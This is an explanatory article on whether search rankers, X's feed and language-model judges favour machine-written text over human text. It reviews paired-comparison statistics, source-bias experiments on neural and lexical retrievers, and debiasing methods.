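# Is machine-written content preferred to human content? What comparison experiments show about search results and feeds

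## The comparisons and the question they are meant to answer

Search engines, social media feeds and AI assistants all do information filtering, which means selecting the few items a person will see from a very large stock. Some of that stock is now machine-written text, which a language model produced either from scratch or by rewriting something a person wrote. Many researchers have tried to find out whether filtering systems favour it. They usually put a human text beside a machine-written text on the same subject and record which one a search ranker, a language model or a human reader picks. They often pick the machine-written one. A choice between two texts gives only weak support to the forecast that commentators draw from this result, that synthetic content will crowd human content out of search results and feeds.

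Whether the forecast is right matters to anyone who writes for an audience, because ranking largely decides who gets read. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that ranking scores are the main factor in how much exposure each candidate post gets on the social network X. The forecast also matters for accuracy. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that language models used as judges may favour text that is familiar to them over text that is factually better. If so, an error in smooth prose could spread further than a correction in rough prose. Someone who asks an AI assistant a question may also see only one answer, built from sources that the assistant chose and the person never compared.

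### How many items become a few

Google's search engine works in three stages, called crawling, indexing and serving. Automated crawlers discover and download pages, an indexing system analyses and stores them, and a serving system matches each query against the index and displays the most relevant results. Google doesn't guarantee that any given page will pass all three stages.

When serving results, modern search systems usually split the work between a retriever, which fetches a shortlist of candidate documents, and a re-ranker, which reorders them. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that this split saves computation. A common kind of retriever converts every document into a list of numbers ahead of time, converts the query into another list, and fetches the documents whose numbers match best. This is fast enough for billions of documents,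 but reducing a whole document to one list loses detail. The more computationally intensive kind of re-ranker reads the query and the document together, so it can pick up a negation or an exact phrase that the retriever lost. Engineers use it only on the shortlist because it has to run a large model once for every document. A page that the retriever misses never reaches the re-ranker, however well it would have scored there.

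Some systems add a "reader", as *LLM2IR* (2026), a paper on retrieval with language models, describes it. The reader processes the top documents and extracts or composes an answer. AI assistants that search the web work roughly this way.

Feeds start from a person instead of a query. X's feed is unusually well documented because the company has published much of its recommendation code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the September 2025 release. When a user opens the For You timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and others they don't. It drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. For each remaining post, a model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The post's score is a weighted sum of those predictions, adjusted by further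 multipliers. With the default values in the code, a reply from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score. If X has switched them on, policy filters then remove posts that its language model, Grok, has flagged as spam, gore, adult or violent. Finally, the system mixes in advertisements and account suggestions.

All 30 ranking weights default to zero in the public code, and X sets the real values elsewhere, so Bekavac and Mayer could see which kinds of engagement the system predicts but not how it weights them. X published a rewritten recommender in January 2026 and a set of weights in August. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* notes that the rewrite still adds up weighted predictions, but the weight on replies fell from 13.5 to 5.0. A change like that can reorder a feed even when the posts and users' preferences stay the same.

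Users' actions in one feed also shape the next. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, explains that most social media recommenders estimate how similar users engaged with similar posts. A new post's reach therefore depends partly on how users responded to comparable posts earlier.

### Turning choices into scores

The experiments leave out nearly all of this. In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two items and picks one. The win rate is the share of trials in which the judge picks the machine-written item, so 50% means no overall preference.

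The psychologist Thurstone set out a theory of such choices in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. He started from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens several times will not always give the same answer. Thurstone proposed that the impression each specimen makes varies around a typical value, following a bell curve. The better specimen usually wins, but when the two curves overlap, the worse one sometimes makes the stronger impression. This happens less often the further apart the typical values are, so the proportion of wins can measure the distance between them. In the simplest version of the theory, where impressions of every specimen vary equally widely, a distance of one standard deviation corresponds to a win rate of 76%.

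The condition about equal variation matters because, without it, equal win rates can reflect unequal distances. In a companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone constructs a case in which specimen B beats A 71% of the time and specimen C beats B 71% of the time, yet the distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B, because impressions of C vary more than impressions of A. Two experiments could likewise produce the same win rate for machine text even though the underlying preferences differ in size.

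Most researchers now use a slightly different model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace its history in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*; the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already arrived at it in the 1920s, for chess. It gives each item a positive score and sets the probability that item A beats item B at

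P(A beats B) = a / (a + b),

where a and b are the two scores. If a machine-written text has a score of 3 and a human text a score of 2, the machine text should win 3/5, or 60%, of their comparisons. Only the ratio counts, so scores of 30 and 20 would mean the same thing. In practice, Hamilton and colleagues observe, the results usually come out very close to Thurstone's.

The model becomes useful when there are more than two items. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, works through a taste test of four versions of a product. Version 2 beat version 1 in 112 of 140 tastings, or 80%. Fitted to all the pairs at once, the model gives version 2 a score of .5193 and version 1 a score of .1082, which implies a win rate of 83%. The two rates differ because the scores also have to fit the other comparisons. Nobody tasted versions 3 and 4 against each other, but their scores of .2294 and .1431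 imply that version 3 would win about 62% of the time. Bradley found that the model usually fits data from food testing well. Where it fails, one of the items often has a characteristic that the others lack, so it may also fit poorly when half the items come from a machine.

An average over judges can also hide disagreement between them. In another of Bradley's examples, two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. Over both tasters, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, a result that is hard to distinguish from indifference. But one taster chose the first diet in one of ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven of ten.

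### What can produce or hide a preference

A confound is a difference between the compared texts, other than the one under study, that could explain the preference. If the machine-written texts in an experiment are also longer, a judge that favours length will appear to favour machine writing.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of length in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four language models summarized 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four language models then judged the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. All of the summaries were machine-written, so authorship cannot explain the 74%. Researchers who compared short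 human summaries with slightly longer machine ones could get a similar figure and mistakenly attribute it to authorship.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to pick an item because of where it appears. A judge that always picks the second text will give machine text a win rate of 100% if the experimenter always puts it second. Zarei and colleagues showed their length-controlled pairs in both orders and required a choice each time. On up to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt, the judge picked the same slot twice and therefore chose a different summary each time. The favoured slot was usually the one next to the article. The strength of the bias varies greatly between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that position had very little effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second slot, choosing it in both orders in 794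 of the 908 pairs for which order affected its answer.

The standard remedy for position bias is to run every pair in both orders and average the results. This stops position from helping either side, but if the verdict changes with the order, each text gets one win. Such pairs pull the win rate towards 50% and can make a real preference look smaller than it is.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, with lower values for more predictable text. If a model gives each word that comes next a probability of one in ten, the text has a perplexity of 10 for that model. "The cat sat on the mat" will normally have a lower perplexity than "the cat sat on the theorem". Language models tend to write text that is predictable to language models, so perplexity is a possible explanation when one model prefers another's writing. *Fairness or Fluency?* cites research suggesting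 that a model's apparent preference for its own output may be part of a broader preference for low-perplexity text. Whether to treat predictability as a confound depends on the question. Its effect should be removed when testing whether authorship matters in itself, but perhaps not when predicting what will rise in a feed, since the machine-written text there may well be more predictable too.

### From a pair to a feed

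People who cite these experiments tend to run together three claims:

1. A judge prefers the machine-written text when it sees the two texts as a pair.
2. A ranking system gives the machine-written text a higher score.
3. Machine-written text gains exposure share in a deployed feed, meaning that it makes up a larger fraction of what users actually see.

Any of these can be true without the others. Readers might prefer a machine-written post that X's model scores low because few people are likely to reply to it. A ranker might show source bias, the tendency to place machine-written text above human text of about the same meaning and relevance, and still change very little for users, because a page that climbs from 90th place to 70th gains almost no readers. Exposure share can rise without any preference for machine-written text. If machine-written posts grow from a tenth of the candidates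 to half, and the rest of the system treats posts the same regardless of who or what wrote them, their share of the feed should grow about as much.

Passing from a preference in a pair to a gain in exposure share therefore takes assumptions, each of which researchers can test.

The texts in an experiment have to be comparable with each other and with what the real system handles. Experimenters often have a model rewrite a human passage, which makes for a clean comparison because the meaning stays roughly constant. But the rewrite also keeps facts that a person gathered. A page that a model wrote from scratch may lack such facts, so a preference for the rewrite is weak evidence that the page would be preferred too.

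The judge must also resemble whatever selects the content in practice. A volunteer who reads two essays closely is not much like a person scrolling through a feed, and neither is much like X's ranker, whose score is a sum of predicted engagements. Even two people doing the same task can have opposite preferences, as the pork tasters did.

In an experiment the two texts usually stand alone, whereas a search result or a post has an author, a source, a position on the screen and a dozen neighbours. A rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 may not resolve this difference, because he meant it for simple decisions. The rule extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to larger sets, so that an item's chance of selection is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. Hamilton and colleagues report that Luce expected the outcome of complex choices made in stages to depend on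 the groupings made along the way. Retrieving, re-ranking and then filtering items is a choice of this kind.

We also need to know what proportion of the candidate items are machine-written, which outsiders can rarely observe. A win rate measures how often one text is chosen over the other when a human text is compared with a machine text, but not how often the two compete.

Finally, the forecast assumes that platform policies don't interfere. Google counts it as spam to use generative AI to produce many pages without adding value for users. The rule covers mass-produced, unoriginal content "no matter how it's created", and sites that break it may rank lower or disappear from results. In May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also cover the AI-generated answers in its search engine, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).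 X's code includes a "slop" score among the labels that Grok can attach to a post, but the labels are off by default in the public code. Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of slop in the release, so outsiders can't tell from it how much machine-written text the score catches, or how much human text it catches by mistake.

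## Search rankers tested on paired human and machine passages

The claim that search systems favour machine-written text goes back largely to one experiment, which a group based mainly at Renmin University of China first released in 2023. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) named this preference "source bias" and warned that human writing might gradually become harder to find. Most later tests of rankers borrow their design, and some borrow their data. The original numbers have held up, but many rankers outside the original test don't consistently favour machine text. A ranker's preference seems to depend heavily on how its developers trained it.

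### Paired rewriting

Dai and colleagues began with two collections of human writing in which people had already marked the documents relevant to each query. SciFact holds 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers and 300 test queries, each a claim to check against the literature. NQ320K holds 109,739 Wikipedia documents and 7,830 test questions. The researchers had the language model Llama 2 rewrite every document, then put the originals and the rewrites into one corpus. They repeated this with ChatGPT on SciFact only, because of the cost.

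The researchers gave each rewrite the same relevance label as its original instead of having people judge it, as is normally done for a new document, reasoning that the meaning had hardly changed. They did not give Llama 2 the queries, so it could not tailor its rewrites to them. If the labels are right, a ranker that responded only to meaning would put each version first about half the time.

Several checks support the inherited labels. An OpenAI model that converts text into numbers was used to compare each rewrite with its original, and most pairs had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. Rankers also did about as well when the corpus contained only rewrites as when it contained only originals. The neural retriever ANCE, for example, put a relevant document first for 41.0% of SciFact queries when every document was a rewrite and for 38.7% when every document was human. ANCE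 therefore ranks human text nearly as well as rewrites when each is searched separately, and the difference appears when the two versions compete in the same search.

The researchers also had people compare 50 triples from each collection, each made up of a query, a human document and its rewrite. The judges were the researchers themselves and some of their colleagues, who did not know which version was which. At least three people labelled each triple, and the majority decided. They judged the two versions equally relevant in every SciFact triple and in 98% of the NQ320K triples. They judged them equal in quality, meaning fluency, coherence and density of information, in 86% of the SciFact triples and 90% of the NQ320K triples. The quality verdicts are less reliable than these percentages suggest, because on SciFact all three judges agreed on fewer than half of the "equal" ones. The judges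 could also declare a tie, which a ranker can't do, and a sample of 50 would miss a small difference in quality that might decide a ranking.

To measure the bias, Dai and colleagues used NDCG, a standard score that rises when a ranker places relevant documents near the top. They calculated it twice on the same ranking, once counting only human documents as correct and once counting only rewrites. They then combined the two scores into a single figure:

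Relative Δ = (human score − machine score) / [½ × (human score + machine score)] × 100%

Relative Δ is the score for human documents minus the score for machine rewrites, divided by the mean of the two. A negative value means that the ranker favoured the rewrites. On the SciFact dataset, the ranker ANCE scored 15.3 for human documents and 24.7 for rewrites at the top position. The difference is −9.4 and the mean is 20.0, so Relative Δ is −47%.

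When relevance is a yes-or-no label, the score at the top position is the percentage of queries for which a relevant document of a given kind, human or rewritten, came first. Across 300 queries, ANCE ranked a relevant human document first 46 times and a relevant rewrite first 74 times. The rewrites therefore won 74 of the 120 queries where a relevant document came first, a win rate of about 62%. In general, the rewrites' win rate at the top position is 50% minus a quarter of Relative Δ, which can range from −200% to +200%.

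The gap also narrows when more of the ranking is counted. Over the top five positions, Relative Δ for ANCE was −14.2%, presumably because the two versions of a document often sit close together, so someone who reads five results may well see both.

### Results for different kinds of ranker

Dai and colleagues tested both lexical and neural rankers. A lexical ranker such as TF-IDF or BM25 counts the words that a query and a document share, and gives rare words more weight. A neural retriever compares lists of numbers that represent the query and the document, so it can match them even when they use different words. The researchers also tested two neural re-rankers, MiniLM and monoT5, on the top 100 documents that BM25 retrieved. The table gives Relative Δ at the top position, in per cent.

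| Ranker | Kind | SciFact, Llama 2 rewrites | SciFact, ChatGPT rewrites | NQ320K, Llama 2 rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TF-IDF | lexical | +25.6 | +30.5 | +70.5 |
| BM25 | lexical | +23.9 | 0.0 | +16.5 |
| ANCE | neural retriever | −47.0 | −31.4 | −26.9 |
| BERM | neural retriever | −37.0 | −32.8 | −51.8 |
| TAS-B | neural retriever | −45.3 | −22.1 | −7.1 |
| Contriever | neural retriever | −25.5 | −31.6 | −22.6 |
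| MiniLM | neural re-ranker | −42.2 | −64.4 | not tested |
| monoT5 | neural re-ranker | −67.3 | −59.4 | not tested |

All four neural retrievers favoured the rewrites in all three tests, and the re-rankers favoured them even more strongly. On the Llama 2 version of SciFact, BM25 had put human documents first more often, but monoT5 reversed this, with 39.7 for rewrites against 19.7 for originals, a win rate of 67%. A first stage that favours human text therefore offers little protection if a neural re-ranker sets the final order. Both re-rankers, MiniLM and monoT5, date from 2020 and are small by present standards, so their results may not carry over to re-rankers built on current language models. Researchers were already using ChatGPT as a re-ranker in 2023, but Dai and colleagues did not test one of that kind, and the later studies of paired rewriting discussed here concentrate on retrievers.

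The size of the bias depends a lot on how the text was rewritten. Dai and colleagues tried nine other instructions with Llama 2, and none of the 36 combinations of instruction and neural retriever favoured human text. The size of the bias varied with no obvious pattern. An instruction to express the text differently while keeping its intent gave a Relative Δ of −50.7% for ANCE and exactly zero for Contriever.

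Results also depend on which model wrote the machine text. *Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared rewrites of SciFact by four language models. Averaged over the six retrievers tested, Relative Δ for the top three results was about −14% for rewrites by Llama 2 and about −4% for rewrites by GPT-4, and one retriever tended to rank the human originals above GPT-4's versions. SciFact is one small collection, but the difference suggests that results from Llama 2, a 2023 model, may not apply to what people are publishing now.

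### Why lexical rankers lean the other way

Dai and colleagues suggested that lexical rankers favour human documents because people also wrote the queries, which therefore share more words with those documents. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, tested this by having GPT-4 rephrase the queries. They rewrote the documents in eight collections with Llama 3 and ran four lexical rankers. With the human queries, all 32 combinations of collection and ranker favoured human documents, one by a negligible margin. With the rephrased queries, all 32 shifted towards machine documents, and half came to favour them.

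The reason is clearest for a ranker called query likelihood. It treats each document as a mix of words with certain probabilities. A document's score is the sum, over the words in the query, of the logarithm of the probability that the mix gives to each word. Huang and colleagues show that the average score over many queries and documents cannot exceed

−KL(Q‖D) + a constant that depends only on the queries,

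where Q is the distribution of words in the queries and D is the distribution in the documents. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far D departs from Q and is zero when they match. The ceiling is therefore highest for documents whose vocabulary resembles that of the queries. Llama 3's rewrites often replaced "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically", so a person who searches with the plainer word is more likely to match the human version.

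The formula alone can't show which passages a ranker will prefer, because a higher upper limit on a score doesn't guarantee a higher score. But the measured preferences fit the formula closely. Across collections and both types of query, the correlation between the gap in divergence and each ranker's preference was between 0.93 and 0.96.

Lexical rankers, which only count words, therefore offer human writers no lasting advantage. AI assistants often write their own search queries, and as more queries come from machines, even these rankers should increasingly favour machine-written documents.

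### The effect of training

Developers had trained all four neural retrievers in the original experiment on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries paired with passages that people marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, saw that this training might explain the result. They reproduced the original figures and then tested retrievers at an earlier stage, when the models had learned only from unlabelled text. Developers can train such "unsupervised" retrievers by, for example, treating neighbouring sentences as a match.

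The unsupervised models did not share a preference. Contriever leaned towards human text on both collections, with a Relative Δ of +19.9% on SciFact and +17.7% on NQ320K. E5 leaned heavily towards the machine rewrites on SciFact (−117.2%) but heavily towards human text on NQ320K (+51.0%). (Xion and Nejdl print the formula without the factor of one half, but their tables include it; −117.2% would otherwise be impossible.) After training on MS MARCO, Contriever leaned towards the rewrites on both collections, at −25.5% on SciFact and −22.6% on NQ320K.

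Some of Xion and Nejdl's other results rest on very few queries. One of the retrievers they trained on MS MARCO themselves, a version of AugTriever, put a relevant human document first for only 3.0% of SciFact queries and a relevant rewrite first for 6.7%. The resulting Relative Δ of −75.9% reflects 9 queries against 20. The Contriever result is more trustworthy because they used the public version of the trained model, which still worked well as a search tool.

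Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), who also studied lexical rankers, ran the widest comparison. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, they tested 13 neural retrievers on 14 datasets from the Cocktail benchmark. Several members of Dai's group built Cocktail by adding Llama 2 rewrites to existing test collections in medicine, finance, science, fact-checking and other fields.

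They also replaced the measure, Relative Δ, which their earlier paper had shown can mislead when people have labelled only some of the documents. In that paper's constructed example, human documents took six of ten places, including the top two, but machine documents scored higher because the highest-placed documents labelled "relevant" were machine-written. The new measure, ΔNDSR@5, ignores relevance. It is the human share of the top five places minus the machine share, with higher places given more weight. It runs from −1 to +1, and a value of −0.10 means that machine documents hold 55% of the weighted places.

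Five of the 13 retrievers were trained mainly on relevance labels. All 70 combinations of these retrievers and the datasets favoured machine text, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. The average for each retriever was between −0.10 and −0.12, so machine text held about 55% of the weighted places. The largest difference was −0.340, for the retriever coCondenser on TREC-COVID, a biomedical collection.

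The other eight retrievers gave mixed results. Five were general-purpose models, which developers train on many kinds of paired text. Of these, BCE strongly favoured human text on most datasets, reaching +0.642 on a dataset of climate change claims, while GTE favoured machine text on 13 of the 14 datasets. The other three retrievers were unsupervised. The preferences of Contriever and E5 varied by dataset. SimCSE favoured human text on almost every dataset, but it was poor at search, so developers are unlikely to deploy it.

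Good search doesn't require a lean towards machine text, although the SimCSE result might suggest it does. On a collection of questions answered from Wikipedia, the general-purpose version of E5 and the relevance-trained DRAGON had the same NDCG, 0.790, but E5 leaned towards human text (+0.153) and DRAGON towards machine text (−0.099).

Comparisons between models can't isolate the effect of training, because the models also differ in other ways. Huang and colleagues therefore trained the three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO. On the MS MARCO test data, Contriever moved from +0.280 to +0.012, E5 from +0.094 to −0.044 and SimCSE from +0.384 to −0.053.

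They describe the shift towards machine text as consistent, which is a little stronger than their tables support. Of the 42 combinations of retriever and dataset, 34 moved towards machine text after training. In the other eight, the retriever already favoured machine text and training weakened the preference. The same happened to E5 in Xion and Nejdl's experiment, where Relative Δ on SciFact shrank from −117.2% to −37.7%. Training on MS MARCO seems to leave retrievers with a fairly mild preference for machine text, whatever their preference was before.

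It's less clear whether other relevance labels would have the same effect. Xion and Nejdl trained four retrievers on the human documents in NQ320K, and all four favoured human text on that collection, with Contriever reaching +96.4%. Huang and colleagues tested a public retriever trained only on Natural Questions, the source of NQ320K. It favoured machine text on all 14 datasets, with an average of −0.263.

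One possible reason for the conflict is that Xion and Nejdl trained and tested on the same collection. Their retrievers may have learned to recognize the style of those documents, or even the documents themselves. Consistent with this, Contriever's score fell to −49.7% when they trained it on the Llama 2 rewrites of NQ320K instead. If this explanation is right, the +96.4% reflects familiarity with the corpus more than how a retriever would rank human pages that were not in its training data.

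### The dispute over perplexity

Dai and colleagues found that the rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals, meaning a language model could predict their words more easily. Most neural retrievers are built from language models, usually BERT or a relative of it, that were trained to fill in missing words. Wang and colleagues argue that this training leads retrievers to score predictable text as more relevant.

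Their first evidence comes from varying the temperature of Llama 2, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. At lower temperatures the rewrites were more predictable (they had lower perplexity), and ANCE gave them higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 on each of three datasets. These correlations were calculated from the averages at each temperature, which usually produces much stronger correlations than using individual documents.

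Even careful rewriting might change the meaning slightly, so Wang and colleagues added a statistical test that economists often use, called two-stage regression. In the first stage, they predicted the perplexity of each document from its source alone:

predicted perplexity = β₁ × S, where S is 1 for a rewrite and 0 for a human document.

In the second stage, they estimated how the retriever's score varied with the predicted perplexity:

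score = β₂ × predicted perplexity + remainder.

Because every human document has a machine rewrite, a document's source should be unrelated to its meaning, so differences in meaning should not affect β₂. Across six retrievers and three datasets, 10 of the 18 estimates of β₂ were negative and statistically significant. Wang and colleagues call the effect relatively weak.

The test has a more basic limitation than the size of the effect. When there are only two sources, β₂ works out to

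(average score of rewrites − average score of originals) / (average perplexity of rewrites − average perplexity of originals).

The denominator is negative because the rewrites are more predictable, so β₂ is negative whenever the rewrites score higher, whatever the reason. Even if the retriever were responding to shorter passages or different vocabulary, the calculation would attribute the higher scores to perplexity. The method assumes that rewriting affects the score only through perplexity, which is the point in dispute.

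Xion and Nejdl tested on individual pairs whether perplexity drives the bias. They attached BERT's word-predicting component to each trained retriever to measure how predictable a passage was to that retriever, not just to language models in general. They then counted how often the more predictable version, the one with lower perplexity, also got the higher relevance score. If perplexity drove the bias, this should happen much more than half the time. On SciFact it happened 42.2% of the time for unsupervised Contriever and 46.1% for the version trained on MS MARCO. The other models they tested were also near or below 50%.

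This counts against a simple perplexity account, but the probe may be unreliable. Training for search changes a model's internal representations, so a component designed for the original BERT may no longer estimate perplexity accurately from them. Noisy estimates would also push the agreement towards 50%.

Retrievers with the same starting point can end up with very different preferences, which is a stronger objection to the idea that they inherit the bias from the language model. Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that word prediction and retrieval pull a model in related directions, which would explain such an inheritance. But Huang and colleagues trained BERT on MS MARCO in several ways, changing only the non-relevant passages in the training data, and the average lean towards machine text varied almost fivefold, between −0.023 and −0.109.

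### Surface features in the training data

Huang and colleagues attribute the preference for machine text to the relevance labels. People tend to mark clear, well-edited passages as relevant, while the non-relevant passages come from the rest of the collection, where the writing is more uneven. A retriever can then score better in training by favoring well-written passages, even when the quality of the writing has no bearing on the query. Machine rewrites benefit because they share some surface features with the passages marked relevant.

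The mathematics of training shows how this can happen. In the usual method, a retriever sees a query, a relevant passage and some non-relevant ones, and learns to score the relevant passage highest. With unlimited data and flexibility, the best possible score for a passage d and a query q is, apart from a term that depends only on the query,

s(q, d) = log [p⁺(d | q) / p⁻(d | q)],

where p⁺ is the probability that d appears as the relevant passage and p⁻ the probability that it appears as a non-relevant one. If we describe each passage by its meaning m and its surface features a, the score splits in two:

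s(q, d) = log [p⁺(m | q) / p⁻(m | q)] + log [p⁺(a | q, m) / p⁻(a | q, m)].

The first part is what a search engine is supposed to measure. The second disappears only if the surface features are equally common among relevant and non-relevant passages with the same meaning. If fluent prose were twice as common among the relevant ones, the best-scoring retriever would add log 2 to the score of every fluent passage, whoever wrote it.

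To check whether the labels differ in this way, the researchers compared the MS MARCO passages that people had marked as relevant with the unmarked ones. The relevant passages had lower perplexity, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and used slightly rarer words. Llama 2's rewrites differed from their originals in the same two ways, with a perplexity gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The first comparison is rough because the unmarked passages probably include some relevant ones.

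They found a similar parallel inside the retrievers. The retrievers represent each passage as 768 numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. The average step from a human passage to its machine rewrite pointed in much the same direction on different datasets. On most of them, it also partly aligned with the average step from a non-relevant passage to a relevant one, far more closely than random directions would.

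The direct link between these features and the retrievers' scores is very weak. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, perplexity's correlations with the scores ranged from −0.033 to −0.021. Even the strongest of these accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. With so many pairs, almost any correlation would be statistically significant, however small.

A weak correlation doesn't rule out this explanation. Most of the documents differ mainly in subject, which has the largest effect on their scores. A human passage and its rewrite have the same subject, so even a small effect of style can decide which ranks higher. Style should therefore matter much less between two pages that contain different information.

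Huang and colleagues present relevance labels as a plausible contributor to source bias, not as its only cause. They treat perplexity and word rarity as two examples among many possible surface features.

### Lengthening the machine passages

Length is another surface feature, and in Cocktail it may favour the machine passages. The rewrites are mostly shorter than the originals, by 19% in the financial collection, and neural retrievers tend to score short passages higher. Zarei and colleagues found that language models judging summaries tend to favour longer ones, so being shorter could put a machine text at a disadvantage when a language model is the judge.

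Huang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to produce new rewrites that were 3% to 45% longer than the human passages, depending on the dataset. The five retrievers trained on relevance labels still favoured machine text in 64 of 70 combinations, but by much less. Averaged over the published figures, ΔNDSR@5 went from about −0.105 to −0.047.

Llama 2 had produced the original rewrites, so the experiment changed the writer as well as the length, and we can't say how much of the drop is due to length. In a separate test on five of the datasets, the researchers used rewrites by another model, Qwen3-32B, and the average size of the lean fell from 0.12 to 0.09, so the writer may account for some of the drop. The results do rule out shortness as the only reason retrievers favour machine passages. They also suggest that many published estimates of source bias would be smaller if the passages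 had been equally long.

### Reducing the bias

To test whether the training data cause the bias, Huang and colleagues changed where the non-relevant passages came from. In the standard method, some come from the general collection and are chosen because they look similar to the query. In the alternative, people had marked every non-relevant passage as relevant to some other query, so the relevant and non-relevant groups both contain well-written answers. The average ΔNDSR@5 went from −0.097 under the standard method to −0.023 under the alternative.

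Average NDCG, a measure of search quality, fell slightly from 0.493 to 0.475. The fall might mean that the alternative made training too easy, since a passage about an unrelated question is easy to reject. To check this, the researchers looked among the passages relevant to other queries and chose the one most similar to the current query. The lean stayed at −0.023, so it depended on the kind of passage rather than on how hard the passage was to reject.

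Their other remedy needs no retraining. They calculated the average step from human passages to rewrites, using 1,100 pairs from datasets other than the one under test, and scaled it to a length of one. Calling this direction n, they adjusted the representation v of every passage:

v′ = v − (v · n) n.

This removes the part of the representation that lies along the human-to-machine direction. Across 14 datasets, it reduced the average lean by amounts ranging from 32% for DRAGON to 87% for ANCE. The ANCE average includes some overcorrection, since its lean on SciFact went from −0.025 to +0.095.

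Wang and colleagues had earlier proposed a correction based on perplexity. It subtracts β₂ times a document's perplexity from its score, which raises the scores of less predictable documents because β₂ is negative. The correction needs only 128 training examples and usually reduces search quality only slightly, but it can overcorrect. On a collection of scientific papers, it moved ANCE's Relative Δ from −1.6% to +26.3%, creating a much larger bias than the one it removed. When Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, about 51% of the original bias remained after their method and about 65% after the perplexity correction.

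We can't tell from these results whether search companies would want to correct the bias. But developers can cut it by three quarters by choosing different training passages, so it is a weak basis for a long-range forecast about search.

### What the paired design leaves out

When each human passage is paired with a machine rewrite, the subject, facts and relevance label stay roughly the same, and each source makes up exactly half of the corpus. On the web, few human pages have a machine-written version with the same content, and differences in content could easily outweigh the small effects of style.

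Independently written machine pages would make a better test than rewrites. In their study of lexical rankers, Huang and colleagues also examined HC3, a collection of questions answered separately by people and by ChatGPT. Like the rewrites, ChatGPT's answers used a less varied range of rare words than the human text, so at least some of the stylistic differences appear even when the machine isn't rewriting a human original. We can't tell from these differences which answer a ranker would place higher, because the two may also differ in accuracy, completeness or relevance.

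The rankers in these experiments use only the text of a query and a passage, without click data, site reputation or spam rules such as Google's policy on mass-produced pages. Any of these could strengthen or cancel a bias in the text model. Click data might raise machine-written pages in the rankings if readers like them, while reputation would probably help established sites, many of which publish human writing.

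The experiments also tested open research models and standard formulas, several of them more than five years old, rather than the search engines most people use. Commercial search engines combine many signals and train on data that outsiders cannot inspect. The choice of training passages alone can change the size of the bias fourfold in a single model, so the results for ANCE or Contriever are a poor guide to which kind of text a current commercial ranker favors, or how strongly.

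## Language models asked to choose between human and machine texts

A language model acts as a selector when it reads several options and picks one, following an instruction in ordinary language, as an AI assistant does when it recommends a product. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of selectors, found that models chose items with machine-written descriptions more often than people did, in one case 89% of the time compared with 36% for people. The models' preference is clear, at least for products. It is harder to say whether it is a bias, because the human comparison is small and the human and machine texts sometimes differed in content as well as style.

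### Products, papers and films

Laurito and colleagues collected human descriptions of three kinds of item. Five language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote a description of every item, and the same five then chose between the human and machine descriptions.

| Items | Human text | What the machine writer received | What the selector had to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
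| 109 products | description from a shopping site | title and a list of features | recommend one product from a marketplace |
| 100 scientific papers | published abstract | the full paper without its abstract | recommend one paper for a literature review |
| 250 films | plot summary from Wikipedia | title and year | recommend one film to buy |

GPT-4 first extracted the product features from the human description, leaving out the promotional prose, so the machine descriptions were based on much the same facts as the seller's. For the papers, the prompt also specified an abstract of about the same length as the human one. Without that instruction, the machine abstracts were two to three times as long.

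Every selector received each pair twice, once in each order. It answered in free text, and a second query extracted its choice. The researchers counted answers with no clear choice as invalid and left them out of the percentages.

For comparison, 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, judged the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 texts without knowing which texts were machine-written. These raters could also say they had no preference. The table shows how often, in per cent, each group chose the item with the machine-written text.

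| Items | GPT-4 as writer: selectors | GPT-4 as writer: people | GPT-3.5 as writer: selectors | GPT-3.5 as writer: people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products | 89 | 36 | 66 | 29 |
| Papers | 78 | 61 | 60 | 49 |
| Films | 70 | 58 | 56 | 57 |

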